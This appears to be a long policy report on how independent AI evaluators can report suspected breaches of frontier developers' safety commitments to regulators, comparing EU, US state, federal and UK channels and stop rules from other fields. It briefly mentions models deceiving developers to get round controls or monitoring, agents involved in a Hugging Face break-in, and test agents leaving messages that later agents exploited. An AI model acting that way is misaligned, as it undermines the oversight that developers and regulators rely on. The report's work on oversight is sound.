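A false accusation can damage a developer, but the people involved have more to lose. A large company can publish a reply within hours, but an engineer publicly blamed for skipping a safety test may struggle to find another job, even if records later show that a colleague ran the test. The case for withholding names is therefore much stronger than the case for withholding the allegation.

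Keeping a report confidential can also cause harm. A hospital may choose a model because the developer claims to have tested it, and other companies may connect the model to their systems. If the claim is false, more people depend on it each day that the report stays confidential. The harm from an unfair accusation doesn't grow in this way, and the risk of making one should fall as the evaluator and the authority check the facts. That risk is therefore a good reason to keep a report confidential at first, but not indefinitely.

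#### The evidence may be dangerous or secret

The public does not need to see a working exploit or a prompt that defeats a biological-weapons filter, though a regulator may. Customer data, model designs and the identity of an employee who spoke to the evaluator also need protection. But an evaluator can often state the allegation without revealing any of this, for example by writing that "the developer released the model without the safeguard its framework requires." Keeping the whole allegation secret is justified only if the allegation itself would help an attacker, such as by naming a filter that isn't working, and only until someone has repaired the filter.

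Material sent to a government can still get out. Officials may store it badly, and in some countries journalists or competitors can request documents under freedom-of-information laws. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the evaluator write a tailored, largely unredacted report for the government body, and that the assessment agreement specify in advance what must still be left out.

#### A regulator can compel records

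The evaluator may have a surprising score while the developer has the logs needed to explain it. A regulator that can demand those logs may be able to settle the matter quickly. It can also ask several developers the same question and notice a pattern that no single evaluator could see.

Not every authority has such powers. South Africa's IRBA regulates auditors, so it has to refer a continuing irregularity to a body that regulates the company. A government institute that tests models by agreement may have no right to demand anything, even if its staff understand the science. An attorney general may have the legal powers but nobody who can read an evaluation transcript. Before sending a report, the evaluator should find out whether the recipient can obtain the records and understand them.

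Authorities can acquire the necessary skills, as they have in other industries. Charnock and colleagues note that the US nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant, and that the main US banking supervisor keeps staff permanently on site at banks with assets above $500 billion. A report to either regulator reaches people who already know the organisation. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors partly because they don't want to rely entirely on governments for technical expertise, capacity and agility. They also propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" whose standards the government would approve. This body could play IRBA's role by checking that reports make technical sense and passing them to an enforcement agency, though it would need a secure way to handle dangerous evidence.

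### When the regulator does nothing

Even if all four premises hold, the regulator might ignore the report. The SEC told GAO that it investigates every Section 10A report, and it received few enough to do so. An authority for frontier AI would probably also receive few reports, since there are only a handful of large developers. If it ignored them, the reason would more likely be a lack of skill or willingness than a lack of time.

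A regulator can receive evidence of wrongdoing and fail to recognise it, and Bernard Madoff's fraud is the best-known example. The financial analyst Harry Markopolos first warned the SEC in 2000 that Madoff's investment returns could not be genuine, and later sent it a much more detailed memo. The SEC had ample legal powers and examined Madoff's business more than once, but it did not uncover the fraud before it collapsed in December 2008. In the meantime, people went on investing with him.

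A regulator may also understand a report and choose not to act, which is easier when the report is confidential. Officials may hope to work for the developer later, or the government may see the company as important to national security and be reluctant to slow it down. A government that is hostile to a developer could also abuse confidentiality by using an unproven report to threaten the company in private, where nobody else can see how weak the evidence is.

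The evaluator may also have no way to tell whether the regulator is investigating carefully or has neglected the report. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, California's Attorney General would not confirm or deny an investigation. This policy is ordinary for prosecutors and protects companies that turn out to be innocent.

These objections mean that a confidential report needs some protection against being ignored or suppressed. They don't justify publishing every suspicion on the first day, because the evaluator would still not have the missing records and the developer might still be innocent.

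### Four ways to limit secrecy

#### A public notice that a report exists

The South African notice shows that the public can learn about a report without reading it. The notice is also less unfair to the company than one might expect, because the company has usually had its 30 days to answer before the notice appears. If management has adequately disclosed the matter in the accounts, the auditor can refer readers to that description. Otherwise, the auditor describes the irregularity and may add that management has stopped it or that it appears to be continuing.

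In the US, at the time of GAO's review, a listed company had five business days to announce publicly that its auditor had resigned or been replaced. It had to disclose certain disagreements with the auditor, and whether the auditor had said it could no longer rely on management's statements. The SEC received about 2,800 of these announcements in the 2002 fiscal year and reviewed them all, partly to find cases where someone should have filed a Section 10A report. An AI evaluator who withdraws from an engagement could similarly warn the public if the contract allows it.

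A bare notice about an AI developer would be riskier. There are so few developers that readers might guess the name even if the notice left it out, and they would probably imagine something worse than the facts. Charnock and colleagues worry about the opposite problem, that merely stating that a review took place could give people a false sense of security. Both problems arise when readers are told that something happened but not what. A useful notice would name the commitment in question, make clear that the suspicion is unproven and give the date by which the evaluator expects to say more.

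Evaluators should not publish their suspicions while these still need to be kept from the developer, but they shouldn't publish a favourable assessment at that stage either. South African auditors can't issue an ordinary clean report while the reporting process is incomplete, and AI evaluators should adopt the same rule. If they can't mention the suspicion, they should delay the assessment.

#### Publication after a deadline

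An evaluator could tell the regulator that it will publish its conclusions after a fixed period unless the regulator gives a reason to wait. Security researchers set deadlines like this for software companies, and they might also work on a slow regulator.

A fixed deadline suits a repair better than an investigation. Ten of the 29 Section 10A cases were still under investigation in May 2003. Some were probably recent, but having so many still open suggests that complicated cases can take a long time. Automatic publication could reveal the investigators' evidence before they had questioned the people involved. It would also be hard to justify if the regulator was making progress.

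It would be better to set a short deadline for a reply and a longer one for publication. The authority might have 30 days to confirm in writing that someone qualified has read the report and to say whether the case falls within its powers. If the authority doesn't answer or declines the case, the evaluator can approach another authority or prepare to publish. If it opens an investigation, the evaluator can wait, but every three months or so should ask the authority for a new reason to keep waiting. This won't work if the developer's contract forbids publication, so the parties have to agree on an exception before the work begins.

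#### A sealed annex

The evaluator can publish the allegation and the reasoning, and send the transcripts, exploits and names only to an authority in a sealed annex. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar division for audit reports. Publishing a hash of the annex would make later changes to it detectable.

Confidential reporting to a regulator would have been useful for METR's heavily redacted November report on Anthropic's research. If the regulator had held the complete version, at least one outsider could have checked METR's interpretation without competitors learning anything.

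A sealed annex keeps dangerous material confidential, but it doesn't protect the developer from a mistaken accusation, because the accusation is public. It therefore works better at the end of an inquiry, after the developer has had a chance to respond, than at the beginning. It also gives the evaluator some room to exaggerate, because readers can't see the evidence. The authority could reduce this risk, if it is willing, by publishing a short statement that the annex supports the published claims.

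#### Copies to two authorities

Two authorities are harder to capture or persuade than one, and less likely to both ignore a report. They can also have different strengths. For example, a prosecutor can demand records and a technical institute can interpret them. If each authority has a 30% chance of ignoring a report and they decide independently, the chance that both ignore it is 9%. But if both answer to the same minister, a single instruction could stop them both, and the second copy would add little. A state and a national authority, or authorities in two countries, would be a better pair.

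When an evaluator sends a report to two authorities, each may assume that the other is handling the case. The evaluator should name both authorities in each copy and ask which will lead. Sending a second copy also increases the risk of a leak, so the dangerous material should go only to the authority that needs it.

Inconsistent legal definitions can also cause problems. Maroun and Wainer argued in *To report or not to report* (2013) that requiring auditors to report wrongdoing improves confidence in audits only if the laws are consistent with one another. South Africa's Companies Act of 2008 had added a second definition of a reportable irregularity, different from the one auditors already used. AI evaluators face a similar difficulty because the same conduct may breach a developer's framework under California law without breaching the EU AI Act. A report to two authorities should explain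 separately which rule each could enforce.

### Applying the options to the score of 12 in 20

In the hypothetical case of the disputed hacking score, the evaluator's 12 successes in 20 runs are reason to doubt the developer's figure of 35%, but they do not show that the model had crossed the 50% threshold. The evaluator should therefore first ask the developer how it got that figure, as an auditor would under Section 10A.

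Suppose the evaluator has used the developer's settings and confirmed that the safeguard is missing, but the developer refuses to show its logs. The evaluator has reasonable cause to believe that the developer broke its framework, and a confidential report to an authority makes sense. The report should give the confidence interval and state that the evidence does not establish a violation. Its most useful part would probably be a request for the logs of every run of that test before the release.

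If the evaluator then followed the South African timetable, the developer would receive a copy within three days and the matter would end in one of three ways within 30 days. The logs might show 70 successes in 200 properly conducted runs, and the evaluator would then tell the authority that the suspicion was probably wrong. The developer might add the safeguard, which would protect users but leave open whether staff had hidden an earlier result. Or the developer might still refuse to explain, and the authority would have to decide whether to compel an explanation.

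Given this evidence, a public notice in the first month would be unfair. Setting a deadline for the authority's reply would do no harm, and a second authority would be worth approaching if the first lacked the technical staff to judge the score. If the evaluator later published, putting the hacking transcripts in a sealed annex would work well, because readers could still follow the statistics without seeing them.

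If the contract allowed it, the evaluator could meanwhile publish the score, such as 12 successes in 20 runs, with the test conditions. It would need the logs to support an accusation that the developer broke its framework.

### Applying the options to an imminent danger

Suppose an evaluator suspects on a Friday that a developer will release a model on Monday with its biological-weapons filter switched off, although the framework requires the filter. The evidence might be no stronger than in the hacking case, perhaps one test and a remark by an engineer. But a mistaken warning would mean a few hours of checking for the developer, or at worst a delayed launch, while waiting for proof could allow a catastrophe. The evaluator should therefore act on a much weaker suspicion than they would need before accusing anyone of misconduct.

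The order of reporting changes too. The evaluator should contact the people who can stop the release and an authority on the same day, without waiting for either to respond. A second authority should get a copy immediately, since the evaluator can't be sure which office will answer on a weekend. South Africa's 30 days and Section 10A's unlimited time for management to respond would both be far too long. The 24 hours that California's SB 53 gives developers to report incidents with an imminent risk of death is a more sensible outer limit for the evaluator.

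Whether to warn the public depends on what people could do with the warning. If a released model is stealing passwords from companies that use it, those companies can disconnect it, so the evaluator should tell them even if the warning embarrasses an innocent developer. If the model's biological-weapons filter is off, ordinary users can't protect themselves, and malicious users would learn from a public warning when to try getting weapons help from the model. The evaluator should keep that warning confidential while the developer or an authority can still restore the filter or withdraw the model.

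In both cases the evaluator keeps the exploits and prompts sealed and publishes no favourable assessment while the matter is open. Once the immediate danger has passed, the slower confidential process can address who switched off the filter and whether they knew what the framework required.

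## Which authorities can receive a report today

As of December 2026, some offices accept reports of suspected violations but can't investigate them, while others can investigate but deal mainly with other kinds of complaint. The European Union comes closest to having one office that can both accept and investigate these reports. California has a working portal, but it accepts only incident reports. New York and Illinois will open their reporting channels in 2027.

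| Office | Who may report | About what | Confidentiality | What the office can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | People with a professional link to a developer | Suspected breaches of the EU AI Act | Confidential, and anonymous if the sender prefers | Demand documents, test the model, restrict or withdraw it, impose fines |
| EU scientific panel | Only the panel can issue an alert, but others can send it evidence | Models that pose a risk at EU level | Members must keep information confidential | Alert the AI Office |
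| California Office of Emergency Services | Developers and members of the public | Critical safety incidents | Exempt from public-records requests | Review the report and pass it on |
| California Attorney General | Certain employees under SB 53; anyone else by ordinary complaint | Violations of state law; employees may also report catastrophic dangers | Exempt from public-records requests | Investigate and sue |
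| New York Department of Financial Services, from January 2027 | Developers; outsiders should check its procedure | Critical safety incidents | Outsiders should check its procedure | Receive reports; the state Attorney General enforces the law |
| Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General, from 2027 | Developers and members of the public | Critical safety incidents | Exempt from freedom-of-information requests | Review reports; the Attorney General can sue |
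| UK AI Security Institute | No statutory channel | No defined subject | Freedom-of-information law applies, with exemptions | Test models by agreement and advise ministers |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | No statutory channel | No defined subject | Freedom-of-information law applies, with exemptions | Test models by agreement and develop standards |
| US Federal Trade Commission | Anyone | Unfair or deceptive business practices | Investigations are normally non-public | Demand documents and seek orders |

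### The European AI Office

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. In November 2025 it opened an online whistleblower tool for reporting suspected breaches. METR directs readers to this tool in its comparison of frontier AI laws. Reports can be in any official EU language, and senders can stay anonymous and still answer the Office's follow-up questions through a secure inbox.

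The Commission designed the tool for people with a professional connection to a developer. An evaluator working under contract would probably qualify, but a researcher who has only used the public product might not. Under the Act, any person or organisation can also complain to the national authority that supervises AI products. The national authority would then have to ask the Commission to act, since only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models.

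The Office can demand documents from the developer. If these aren't enough, it can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. If the evaluator with 12 successes in 20 runs submitted a report, the Office could request the developer's logs and repeat the test with more runs. It can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. But the report must allege a breach of the Act, not just of the Code of Practice.

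The Act also created a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts, who can send the AI Office a "qualified alert". To send one, the panel needs reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the criteria for the Act's strictest rules on general-purpose models. An evaluator can't issue an alert, but can give the panel evidence for one. The alert must describe the facts and explain the panel's reasons. An alert gives the Office grounds to test the model but doesn't oblige the Office to do anything.

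The panel issues alerts about the risks models pose, not about whether developers keep their promises. It is therefore a sensible place to send evidence of a dangerous capability that the developer missed, but not evidence that staff skipped a test on a harmless model.

### California's portal for incidents

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) to run a reporting mechanism for "a frontier developer or a member of the public". Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a portal where both groups can report critical safety incidents confidentially. An outside evaluator therefore doesn't need to be an employee to use the portal.

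The difficulty is the definition of a critical safety incident, which covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

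This law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

The list doesn't include a skipped safety test or the imminent release of a model with its biological-weapons filter switched off, although people might be dead by the time that release led to a reportable incident. Even the break-in at Hugging Face doesn't clearly qualify. Someone would have to show that it caused harm from a risk on the scale the law describes, or that the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its controls. The portal is therefore useful for reporting some disasters and some deceptive models, but it was a mistake to give the public no equivalent channel for reporting broken commitments, even though the same law makes them punishable.

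Under SB 53, the office "shall review" reports from developers but only "may review" reports from the public. The law gives it no power to demand records or punish anyone. Its main option is to pass a report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or another state agency, after strongly considering risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. From 2027, it must publish anonymised figures on the incidents it has reviewed.

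The law exempts incident reports from public-records requests, so a journalist or competitor can't obtain one that way. It does not expressly stop the office from contacting the developer, which the office might need to do to check the facts. An evaluator who doesn't want the developer to know about the report should say so at the top and leave out anything that would identify an employee.

#### The Attorney General

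Only California's Attorney General can sue for the civil penalties in SB 53, so that office is the best place to report a suspected violation. SB 53 lets "covered employees", meaning employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, report to the Attorney General. The law does not create a similar channel for outsiders, but anyone can send the Attorney General an ordinary complaint. California's general public-records law exempts such complaints from disclosure, and the Attorney General can subpoena a developer's records.

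Some evaluators are arguably covered employees, because they assess exactly these risks and the definition doesn't state whose employees it means. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, think a good lawyer could make the case for certain contractors. But they also report that lawmakers cut protections for outside evaluation organisations from the bill at the last minute. A court considering this history might well conclude that the Legislature meant to leave them out.

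Ganz and Koch warn that a non-disclosure agreement can prohibit an evaluator from reporting a concern to a regulator, or even to the developer's own board. A public portal doesn't release an evaluator from such an agreement. A contracted evaluator should therefore read the contract and get legal advice before using either office.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to METR, developers will have to report critical safety incidents to the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. The department mainly regulates banks and insurers, so it has experience supervising companies but has not had to judge whether a frontier model deceived its developer. Until the department publishes its procedure, an evaluator should not assume that it will accept outside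 reports.

Illinois' *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is clearer about outsiders. It copies California's wording and lets members of the public report critical safety incidents. It also copies the narrow definition of those incidents, and officials again "may" review what the public sends them. METR says the law takes effect in January 2027, when large developers must start filing disclosure statements. Cooley, a law firm, gives 2028 as the effective date, which is right for the framework and audit duties.

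Illinois improves on California in two ways that should help an evaluator. Developers must report incidents to the Attorney General as well as the emergency agency, so the office that can sue learns of them immediately. The agency must also charge large developers for the cost of administering the law. If it spends some of this money on technical staff, it may be able to understand the evidence it receives.

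The 72-hour limit in Illinois starts when a developer learns facts that support a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. A well-documented letter from an evaluator could supply those facts. The developer would then have to tell the state within three days or risk a penalty, even if a contract barred the evaluator from contacting the state. This is a good reason to send the developer an incident report in writing and record when it was delivered. A skipped test doesn't start the deadline, so reporting one in writing would not have the same effect.

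### Testing partners and enforcement agencies

The government bodies that understand frontier models best often have the least power over their developers. The UK's AI Security Institute, a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has no statutory power to demand a model, inspect a developer's records, stop a release or impose a fine. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, also lacks these powers, so both bodies rely on developers' permission to test models.

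An evaluator might still want to consult one of these institutes. Their staff can judge whether 12 successes in 20 runs deserve attention, and may have tested the same checkpoint. But an institute that confronts the developer with an allegation of misconduct risks losing its own access, much as a private evaluator does. A report to either institute should therefore ask for technical advice or accompany a report to an agency with legal powers.

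In the US, the best-known agency of that kind is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). It accepts complaints from anyone through its website and can demand documents from a company. The complaint should identify a statement that would mislead consumers, such as a developer's claim to have completed a test it skipped. For a first deception, the FTC can usually seek an order but not a fine. It stores complaints in a database that other law-enforcement agencies can search, so an evaluator shouldn't paste an exploit or an employee's name into the online form.

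The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which receives auditors' reports under Section 10A, also takes tips from the public. It would be interested if a developer had told investors it was following its safety framework when it wasn't. This can apply even if the developer's shares don't trade on an exchange. However, neither the FTC nor the SEC has a general mandate over AI safety, and an evaluator who can't point to misled consumers or investors may get no response from either.

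Britain has no regulator with that mandate either. The Competition and Markets Authority can decide for itself that a company has misled consumers, and since April 2025 it has been able to fine companies up to 10% of worldwide turnover for doing so. It might take up a false public claim about safety testing. The Information Commissioner's Office can investigate the misuse of personal data, and might take up a leak of users' conversations. If a developer missed a safety threshold and kept it secret, but made no misleading statement and mishandled no data, an evaluator could tell the AI Security Institute, but the institute couldn't compel the developer to answer.

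### Audit reports in Illinois

SB 315 will create the first US state requirement for annual independent audits of frontier developers, according to Cooley. The audits begin in 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer if that is later. The auditor must describe any material deviation from the law's framework and transparency requirements, explain the reasons for it and assess the developer's internal controls. METR interprets this as checking whether the developer followed its framework, not whether its models are safe. Such an audit is well suited to finding the suspected violations that California's portal excludes.

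The auditor gives the report to the developer. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency agency and the Attorney General. Officials can request access to the report, but the developer may still redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws.

Avoiding embarrassment is not a listed reason for redaction, so a finding that the developer skipped a required test should reach the Attorney General, but the supporting evidence may not. A developer could plausibly redact the name of the test, the score and the description of the missing safeguard, leaving officials with a conclusion they can't easily check. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, but the law gives the auditor no role in confirming that the redactions were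 fair.

The process may also be slow. Suppose an auditor discovers in March 2028 that the developer skipped a test, but does not deliver its annual report until December. The Attorney General might not learn of the skipped test until January 2029, ten months after the discovery. In South Africa, a financial auditor in a similar position would have to write to the regulator without delay.

SB 315's audit provisions neither require nor expressly permit the auditor to report a suspected breach directly to the state. They do let the developer impose confidentiality requirements, ban copying and restrict note-taking. An auditor could reasonably argue that a developer may use these restrictions only to protect the interests named in the law, and that hiding a violation from the Attorney General isn't one of them. No court has considered this argument yet.

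SB 315 also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase used in financial auditing. A financial auditor's duty to alert a regulator comes from Section 10A, part of a statute about listed companies, not from those standards. Illinois would have had to write its own version to give AI auditors the same duty.

The law exempts unredacted reports and auditors' working papers that come into the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests, which suggests that lawmakers thought officials might sometimes obtain more than the redacted report. The state could presumably get these documents through a lawsuit, but it would be simpler to let the auditor send them in confidence when it finds a material deviation.

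Developers may try to limit what auditors write down. Cooley, a law firm that represents companies, warns them that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and advises them to review the role of legal privilege in the process. This is ordinary advice, but it suggests that before an audit starts, the auditor should agree with the developer on which documents lawyers can withhold, and should record any refusal in the report.

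### California's two audit laws

California has chosen to regulate AI evaluators before requiring frontier developers to hire them. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets standards for verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

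California's SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote it, describes a voluntary framework under the state's Government Operations Agency. The agency will set requirements for the expertise, methods and independence of "independent verification organizations" and convene working groups on safety standards. According to a news item on the senator's website, the agency has until 1 January 2028 to certify such organisations. The senator's summary of what the law does lists neither a duty nor a right to report a developer to the state.

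A certified organisation would still have a contract with the company it examines. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who was behind both laws, raised this possible conflict of interest with Jefferson Public Radio. Certification might reduce the problem by making an evaluator less dependent on one developer's approval. It would help more if the agency also refused to certify any organisation whose contracts barred reports to public authorities, though the agency would need to check that SB 813 allows this condition.

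AB 1405 deals with auditors' conduct and confidentiality. Under the original bill, an auditor could disclose a client's confidential information with the client's written permission or in certain other cases, such as to obey a subpoena, answer an official inquiry from a state or federal regulator, or make a disclosure that another law specifically permitted, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *AB 1405* (2025). The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* describes much the same limits in a later version. Lawmakers later amended the bill and replaced "enrollment" with "registration" in its title, so an auditor should check these exceptions against the final text.

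Under those terms, an auditor could give a regulator information on request but couldn't volunteer it. Suppose the auditor finds that staff replaced a test result of 58% with one of 35%. The auditor could supply both figures if the Attorney General asked for the test results, but would need a law that specifically permits the disclosure to report them without being asked. SB 53's public portal might provide that permission for a critical safety incident, but it doesn't mention auditors or confidential information, and it doesn't cover a swapped test result.

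The original bill also applied its rules only to audits that a state law requires. Cooley notes that neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires an audit. The limits on disclosure would therefore not have covered most of the work that evaluators now do for frontier developers, which is governed by their contracts instead. The bill's channel for reporting misconduct was for complaints about auditors. That channel makes sense, but California should also have given auditors somewhere to report a dishonest client.

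Newsom also assembled a group of experts. Jefferson Public Radio reported that the group was due to recommend in November whether California should require evaluators inside the companies developing the most powerful systems, and whether it should set standards for AI audits. Neither measure would by itself let an evaluator contact the state. Lawmakers would need to include reporting rights in any requirement for embedded evaluators, who are the most likely to see internal records and may have agreed to the strictest confidentiality terms.

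### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence includes a promise to work with outside auditors, but no law backs that promise. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. According to NPR, the companies pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices.

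These are commitments by the companies and place no duty on the auditor. NPR's account mentions no authority that should receive an auditor's concerns. The accord also covers a board committee, which would be the most natural recipient, but it is part of the developer and not an outside authority. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. An evaluator could write to that person, but a voluntary pledge gives its overseer no power to demand a developer's records.

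The accord may still be useful as evidence. If a developer signed it and then publicly claimed an independent audit that never took place, the FTC could examine the claim as a possible deception. The evaluator should then report the false claim, because breaking the pledge is not itself illegal.

### The federal bill

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would go further than any of these measures by requiring some outside assessors to alert the government. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July 2026 with four co-sponsors from both parties. As introduced, the bill would require the largest developers, probably about five companies, to each hire a licensed verification organisation for continuing assessment. These organisations would have 72 hours to refer certain dangers to the Commerce Department.

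The Secretary of Commerce could then suspend or restrict a model, including its use inside the company, after a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, renewable only on a fresh finding. The duty to refer improves significantly on SB 315, because the verification organisation would not have to wait for the developer to pass on an annual report. But the emergency powers are for imminent catastrophes, so the duty would not help with a skipped test or a false statement that posed no immediate danger.

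The bill would also create a confidential federal channel for incident reports from developers and the public. The bill's definition of a critical safety incident includes loss of control over a model even if nobody is hurt, so the Hugging Face break-in would probably qualify, though it might not in California. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would be in charge, but the bill would not give that official power to issue subpoenas or demand documents. Outside the emergency procedure, an evaluator could again be reporting to an office that can't obtain the evidence the evaluator lacks.

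In return, the bill would override state laws on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. This would probably displace much of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, including the Illinois audits before the first one begins. A single national channel would be simpler for evaluators than three state ones, but the system would be worse if attorneys general who can investigate were replaced by a federal office that can only read what it receives. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

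## Whether evaluators must stop their own investigation

An evaluator who has reported a suspected violation, or is about to, has to decide how much of their own work to continue. Telling them to stop could mean telling them to:

- end a test that is harming someone or has gone beyond what they have permission to do;
- end their inquiry into whether the developer broke a commitment;
- end the engagement and withdraw from all work with the developer;
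- keep silent towards the developer about the suspicion or the report.

These acts can conflict. If an evaluator who is trying to keep silent halts a scheduled test, the developer may guess why. An evaluator who withdraws from the engagement loses the access that the inquiry depends on. Neither California's SB 53 nor Illinois' SB 315 requires evaluators to do any of the four after making a report, so for now the decision depends on their contracts and judgement. Other fields have had longer to write rules, most of which require only one or two of these acts.

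### Stop rules in other fields

In 2020, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered civilian federal agencies to publish policies for outsiders who look for flaws in their systems, and gave them a template. Under the template, researchers may use an exploit only as far as needed to confirm that a vulnerability exists. Once they have confirmed it, or have come across sensitive data such as personal or financial information, the instruction is to "stop your test" and notify the agency immediately. They can still analyse what they have. The rule makes sense because after one successful entry has proved that a system was open, another would expose more data and prove little.

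British money-laundering law mainly restricts what people can disclose. Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, people working in banks, accountancy firms and other regulated businesses commit an offence if they reveal that someone has reported a suspicion, or that an investigation is under way or being considered, and the disclosure is likely to prejudice an investigation. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. A separate offence, with a maximum of five years, covers falsifying, concealing or destroying documents relevant to an investigation that the person knows or suspects is happening.

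The Act also makes a bank wait before it carries out a suspicious transaction. The National Crime Agency has seven working days to refuse consent, and the bank may go ahead if it hears nothing. A refusal blocks the transaction for 31 days, which a court can extend. But the Act doesn't order the bank to stop examining its own records, and industry guidance allows staff to ask a customer tactful questions about an unusual payment. The Money Laundering Regulations 2017 release a firm from further checks on a customer only if it has already made a report and the checks would amount to tipping off.

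Government auditors have a more flexible rule. The US Government Auditing Standards, often called the Yellow Book, apply to audits of government programmes and of many organisations that receive federal money. Under these standards, auditors should avoid interfering with investigations and legal proceedings. Some laws require auditors to report signs of fraud to the police or another investigating authority before they do any more work on the matter. If an investigation has begun, the auditors must consider how it affects the audit. They may cooperate with the investigators, postpone all or part of the audit, or withdraw. Auditors therefore normally pause because of another body's investigation or a specific law, not because of their own suspicion.

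Auditors of listed companies often have to investigate further when they learn of a possible illegal act. US auditing standards require them to find out what happened and, if possible, to question managers senior to those involved. Under Section 10A, they must work out whether an illegal act is likely to have occurred before the matter can reach the regulator.

| Rule | Test or transaction | Inquiry | Engagement | Silence towards the subject |
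|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's disclosure template | Must stop once the flaw is confirmed or sensitive data appears | May analyse what has already been found | No rule | None; must notify the agency immediately |
| UK Proceeds of Crime Act | Must wait for consent | May continue if it doesn't tip off the customer | No rule | Required if disclosure is likely to prejudice an investigation |
| US Government Auditing Standards | No rule | May have to pause for an official investigation | May withdraw or postpone | No general rule |
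| US rules for auditors of listed companies | No rule | Must continue until the auditor can reach a conclusion | May resign if the company doesn't act | None; must inform management |

None of these rules requires a person to stop investigating merely because they have become suspicious. An AI evaluator who stopped for that reason would be following a stricter rule than banks or auditors do.

### Whether the reasons for stopping apply to AI

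People give four main reasons for stopping: the work has gone outside its agreed scope, it is unsafe, it may spoil evidence, or it may warn the suspect.

Evaluators should stay within the agreed scope because they usually work by permission. A developer can authorise attacks on its own model, but not on a stranger's server. If a developer admits an assessor to test its monitoring and the assessor starts searching engineers' messages for a motive, the developer has a fair reason to end the access and an easy way to discredit the report. But an evaluator's mandate may include investigating the suspected breach, and for some evaluators that includes asking about motive. An auditor under SB 315 must explain the reasons for a material deviation from a framework, which is hardly possible without asking staff why it happened.

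Safety is a decisive reason to halt a test that can affect outsiders, such as one in which an agent with internet access tries to break into computers. It is almost never a reason to stop reading a log or comparing a system card with a framework. Even if the released model lacks a promised safeguard, a closed test of that model may be no more dangerous than before.

The risk of spoiling evidence depends on the kind of evidence. A financial investigator who handles an original document may damage it, but an evaluator who sends another prompt to a fixed checkpoint doesn't alter the model. However, further runs can change the environment in which the model is tested. In the UK AI Security Institute's July runs, one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, according to the institute's *Incident Report*. Those later runs were no longer independent of the earlier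 ones, and anyone calculating a success rate from all of them would have to account for that.

Questioning can damage a witness's testimony much more easily than testing can damage a checkpoint. If an evaluator asks an engineer, "Did your manager tell you to hide the 58%?", the engineer may later find it hard to tell what they remember from what the question suggested. A trained investigator would begin with an open question and keep an exact record of the answer. Few people who are good at testing models have had this training.

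Evaluators can also alert a suspected developer through their testing alone. The developer's servers record their requests, so the developer could notice a sudden switch from mathematics problems to the one test it is suspected of skipping. No equivalent of the British tipping-off offence covers reports about AI safety, and many testing agreements require evaluators to show their findings to the developer. A general rule against telling the developer would break those agreements and delay repairs.

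A narrower form of silence is easier to defend. The evaluator tells the engineers about a missing safeguard but, while disclosure could harm the investigation, does not tell them that an authority has received a report or who supplied the information. British law similarly allows a professional adviser to warn a client in order to dissuade them from committing an offence, even though the warning might otherwise count as tipping off.

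### Evidence that may disappear

The strongest objection to stopping early is that nobody else may be able to finish the investigation. An attorney general may have no staff who can rerun an agent evaluation, and the developer may withdraw the checkpoint before the office hires an expert. The main model in the Hugging Face break-in was already unavailable to METR and Redwood when they investigated, although they began within weeks of the attack and had OpenAI's cooperation.

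Records also disappear for ordinary reasons. According to the commentary in SC Media, logs expire, one team may run a test while another manages the software behind it, and someone can change a configuration without recording which runs used it. Evaluators are often the only outsiders who know which records to save.

Stopping as soon as suspicion arises can also make the evidence less accurate. Suppose the evaluator in the hacking example had planned 60 runs and became suspicious when 12 of the first 20 succeeded. If the model's true success rate is 45%, the remaining 40 runs should produce about 18 more successes, for a total of 30 in 60, or 50%. An evaluator who had to stop at 20 would report 60%, because the rule would end the count when the results looked worst for the developer. Finishing the planned runs would also narrow the 95% confidence interval from 36–81% to about 37–63%.

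This is also consistent with the reasoning behind CISA's template. A security researcher stops after establishing that a vulnerability exists, and 12 successes in 20 runs don't yet establish that a model crossed a 50% threshold.

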